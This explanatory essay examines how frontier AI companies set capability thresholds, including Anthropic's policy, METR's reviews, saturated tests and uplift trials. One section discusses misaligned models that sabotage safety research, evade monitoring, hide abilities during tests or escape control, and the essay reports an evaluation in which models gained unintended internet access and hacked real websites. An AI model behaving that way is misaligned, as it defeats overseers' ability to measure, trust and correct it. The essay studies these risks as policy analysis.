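Three of the four thresholds refer to a kind of person, whom the policy describes fairly precisely. The well-funded team has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and could recruit from perhaps hundreds of specialists. An AI counts as replacing Anthropic's researchers only if it costs no more than about five times as much as they do.

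Other companies have made similar comparisons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined its "High" level in biology by the help a model gives novices with basic technical training, and in AI research by comparison with a mid-career research engineer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework included a level at which a model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI.

A company then needs a test for each definition. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide. One test it now uses is CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report. CoBench gives a model problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved in their own work and measures how many it can diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.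 Its best model at the time, known as Model 2 and used only inside the company, scored 62.8%.

Finally, people at Anthropic judge the results. Experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether it is adequate. The policy requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. So Anthropic's own view of whether a model has crossed the threshold largely determines whether outsiders must check that view.

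Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it used to. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Safeguards that exist on paper may also not be running, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

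### Danger before the threshold

A threshold based on replacing a person can be reached too late, because a machine may be dangerous long before it has all of that person's skills. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 70 spent writing and running code and 30 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the coding ten times as fast but doesn't help with the decisions, the project takes 7 + 30 = 37 days, so research is 2.7 times as fast even though the AI can't replace a single researcher.

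METR (2026) raised this problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but objected that the argument left out how much AI might speed up AI research before fully automating it.

The current policy partly deals with this through its second condition, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which means two years' progress in one. If the effective scale of AI training, counting both extra computing power and better methods, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. The project in the example might not be enough to cause this, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the progress.

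This condition has produced the best-documented possible case of a threshold that triggered late. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

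Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the models had crossed the line, the harm so far is lost time to prepare. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats a doubling only as a possible early sign of the real danger, which is effective scale growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year.

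Rewording a threshold can also mean that AI reaches it later. The threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give dangerous groups significant help without meeting the new definition. Mowshowitz considers replacing an expert a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring every other route to a weapon. A group that already has a competent biologist might need AI to solve only one difficult step, which requires much less ability than replacing a specialist.

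He no longer takes thresholds literally. He would expect a company to change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to act anyway if a model was obviously risky but stayed below the threshold. Anthropic did something like the second in April, when it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, even though none of its four thresholds covers hacking. That was a sensible decision, but thresholds are meant to settle such decisions before a company has a valuable product waiting for release.

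### Passing the test without the skill

A threshold can also trip too early, when a model passes a test without having the practical ability the test is meant to represent. Written biology tests are prone to this. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of OpenAI's model without its usual biology filters scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with 21.6% for experts. A threshold based on that test alone would class the model as a superhuman virologist, even though it did worse than its predecessor on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. None of these scores measures how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

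In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger biology safeguards to Claude Opus 4, possibly before the model had reached the threshold for them. Anthropic did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In Active Site's trial that summer, beginners who used leading models without such safeguards completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than beginners without AI.

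It is hard to be sure that these safeguards came too early, because the trial was small and tested only people working alone, while Anthropic's definition also covers groups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says the company has strong biology safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

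Safeguards that take effect early or cover too much inconvenience legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A false alarm can waste a biologist's afternoon, whereas a missed one could contribute to an epidemic, so it is usually better for a safeguard to take effect too early than too late. But a company whose safeguards often block innocent people will be under pressure to weaken them.

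### Tests that every model passes

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if models below the threshold tend to fail it. Once nearly all of them pass, the test is saturated. Suppose a model above the threshold would pass 99% of the time and one below it 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is above the threshold by only 99/95, or about 1.04. The developer learns almost nothing from the pass and can say only that it can't rule out a dangerous level of capability.

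METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, describes most of the tests of autonomy as saturated. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's own clearest tests no longer register improvements either.

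When tests can no longer settle what a model can do, developers rely on more subjective evidence. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher, and cited a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, people find such questions hard to answer accurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

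Outside evaluators also come to depend more on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Scores on many benchmarks don't help much if most of the benchmarks are saturated or measure similar skills.

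### When low risk depends on limited ability

The August report also covered the risk that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research, tamper with the training of its successors or escape human control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training that made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

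METR's review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR states that it removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

If limited ability is the main reason for calling a model safe, that judgment depends on measuring the ability correctly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that it has the skills for serious sabotage, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.1%. If the chance that it has the skills is really 30%, the risk is 3%, thirty times as high.

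The true increase could be even larger, because the three chances are not independent. A model skilled enough to secretly carry out sabotage would probably also be better at avoiding monitoring and behaving well during tests. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists the possibility that they do among its limitations and, according to Mowshowitz, concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

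People are especially likely to misjudge a model's ability to carry out sabotage because they know what an incompetent human saboteur looks like. METR saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and make poor choices about how to measure success in a research task. An employee with those weaknesses would probably be bad at a long deception too, but a model might not be. Anthropic tests covert skills directly, such as whether a model can reason without writing its thoughts down or disguise what it is doing, which is better than inferring one weakness from another. These tests are persuasive only if the models don't recognise them as tests and hold back.

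Mowshowitz agrees that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

### What human comparisons do well

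Despite these failures, defining danger by comparison with people has advantages. A minister or a journalist can understand "helps someone with a science degree make a known weapon", while a score of 61% on a virology test means little without knowing that experts scored 21.6%. Human baselines also let evaluators give people and models the same tasks. Such comparisons showed forecasters that they had misjudged both the virology test and the laboratory trial.

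Human comparisons also connect a model's ability to the reasons a harm has been rare, such as a shortage of people who can design a new weapon. Anthropic's policy measures its threshold for new weapons against a world with only the AI of 2023. Without a fixed date, Anthropic would compare each model with its slightly weaker predecessor, and small improvements could add up to a large danger without any one seeming significant.

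Thresholds based on how much AI helps a person are much safer than those based on whether it can replace one. Evaluators can test whether AI significantly helps a novice by measuring what the novice achieves with it, however strange the model's mix of abilities. To replace a specialist or a researcher, AI must have nearly all of that person's skills, including ones that may be irrelevant to the danger, so thresholds based on replacement are more likely to trigger late. Thresholds based on helping someone mostly go wrong during testing, when a company gives the model a written exam instead of measuring how much it helps a novice.

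### Other ways to set a threshold

A threshold for a single skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, would catch a narrow but dangerous model early. It would have suited Mythos Preview. But somebody must think of the right skill beforehand, and most catastrophes require several skills together. A long list of single skills would miss some dangers and raise many false alarms. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Those lighter safeguards would make false alarms less burdensome.

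Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind would instead give each model a profile showing how far above or below human level it is in each ability. Regulators could then compare a model that is highly persuasive but often wrong with one that is good at hacking and easily talked out of its safeguards. They could also see which abilities are improving fastest. If models were about to become much better at finding software flaws, for example, power companies and banks could strengthen their defences first.

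Morris and colleagues want developers to watch both the peaks in a model's abilities and the floor, the general level below which those abilities rarely fall. They expect a rising floor to make dangerous peaks more likely and to help a model combine skills into a complex plan, such as one for a biological attack. An uneven model could cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal with great skill and little common sense. But it might be less likely to escape human control, since it would still need people to make up for its weaknesses.

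A profile of abilities fits the differences between threats better than a single threshold does, but it is not ready to replace thresholds. Morris and colleagues call for research on how such profiles relate to real harm. Their jaggedness index can't serve as a threshold by itself, since a peak in poetry raises it as much as an equal peak in hacking. Choosing which abilities to include is also difficult. One official list of job skills has about 14,000 entries, while a short list based on human psychology could miss dangerous skills that people don't have. Morris and colleagues also suggest that a model whose weakest ability is very low is less likely to do significant harm, whatever its peaks. That is doubtful for misuse, because a criminal can supply whatever the model lacks.

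Uplift trials like Active Site's come closest to measuring the harm itself. They are the best way to correct for a threshold that models reach too early, because a model can't pass a trial just by knowing the answers. But they are too slow and expensive to run before every release, and a trial of novices can't show what an expert team or an AI agent working alone could do. Companies could instead run occasional trials to check whether their quicker tests predict uplift.

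A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, to allow for measurement errors and progress between tests. Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, 22.2 points below the 85% that Anthropic associates with replacing its researchers. That was 12.5 points above Mythos 5 and 8 points above Mythos Preview, so two or three more improvements of that size would reach 85%. A company that needs a year to build better security should therefore start well before then. The right margin depends on how long the safeguard takes to build, which a company can estimate more easily than how closely a model resembles a researcher.

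How a policy handles doubt matters as much as the width of the margin. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Under the current policy, a model reaches the research threshold if Anthropic determines that it could replace the researchers, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress. When the evidence is unclear, the approach used for Opus 4 leads to safeguards, but the current policy may not.

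Rules based on computing power avoid human comparisons. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. A developer can usually calculate this figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and no one has to guess which tasks need intelligence. But as methods improve, the same abilities take less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, as in one of Anthropic's illustrations, an equally dangerous version of a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, both below California's threshold.

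Revenue is an even more indirect measure. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure from January 2027. This spares small companies that could hardly afford the paperwork, but a small company can build a model with one dangerous skill. Such rules make most sense for deciding who must test their models and report the results, as long as regulators can extend them to a smaller developer whose model proves dangerous.
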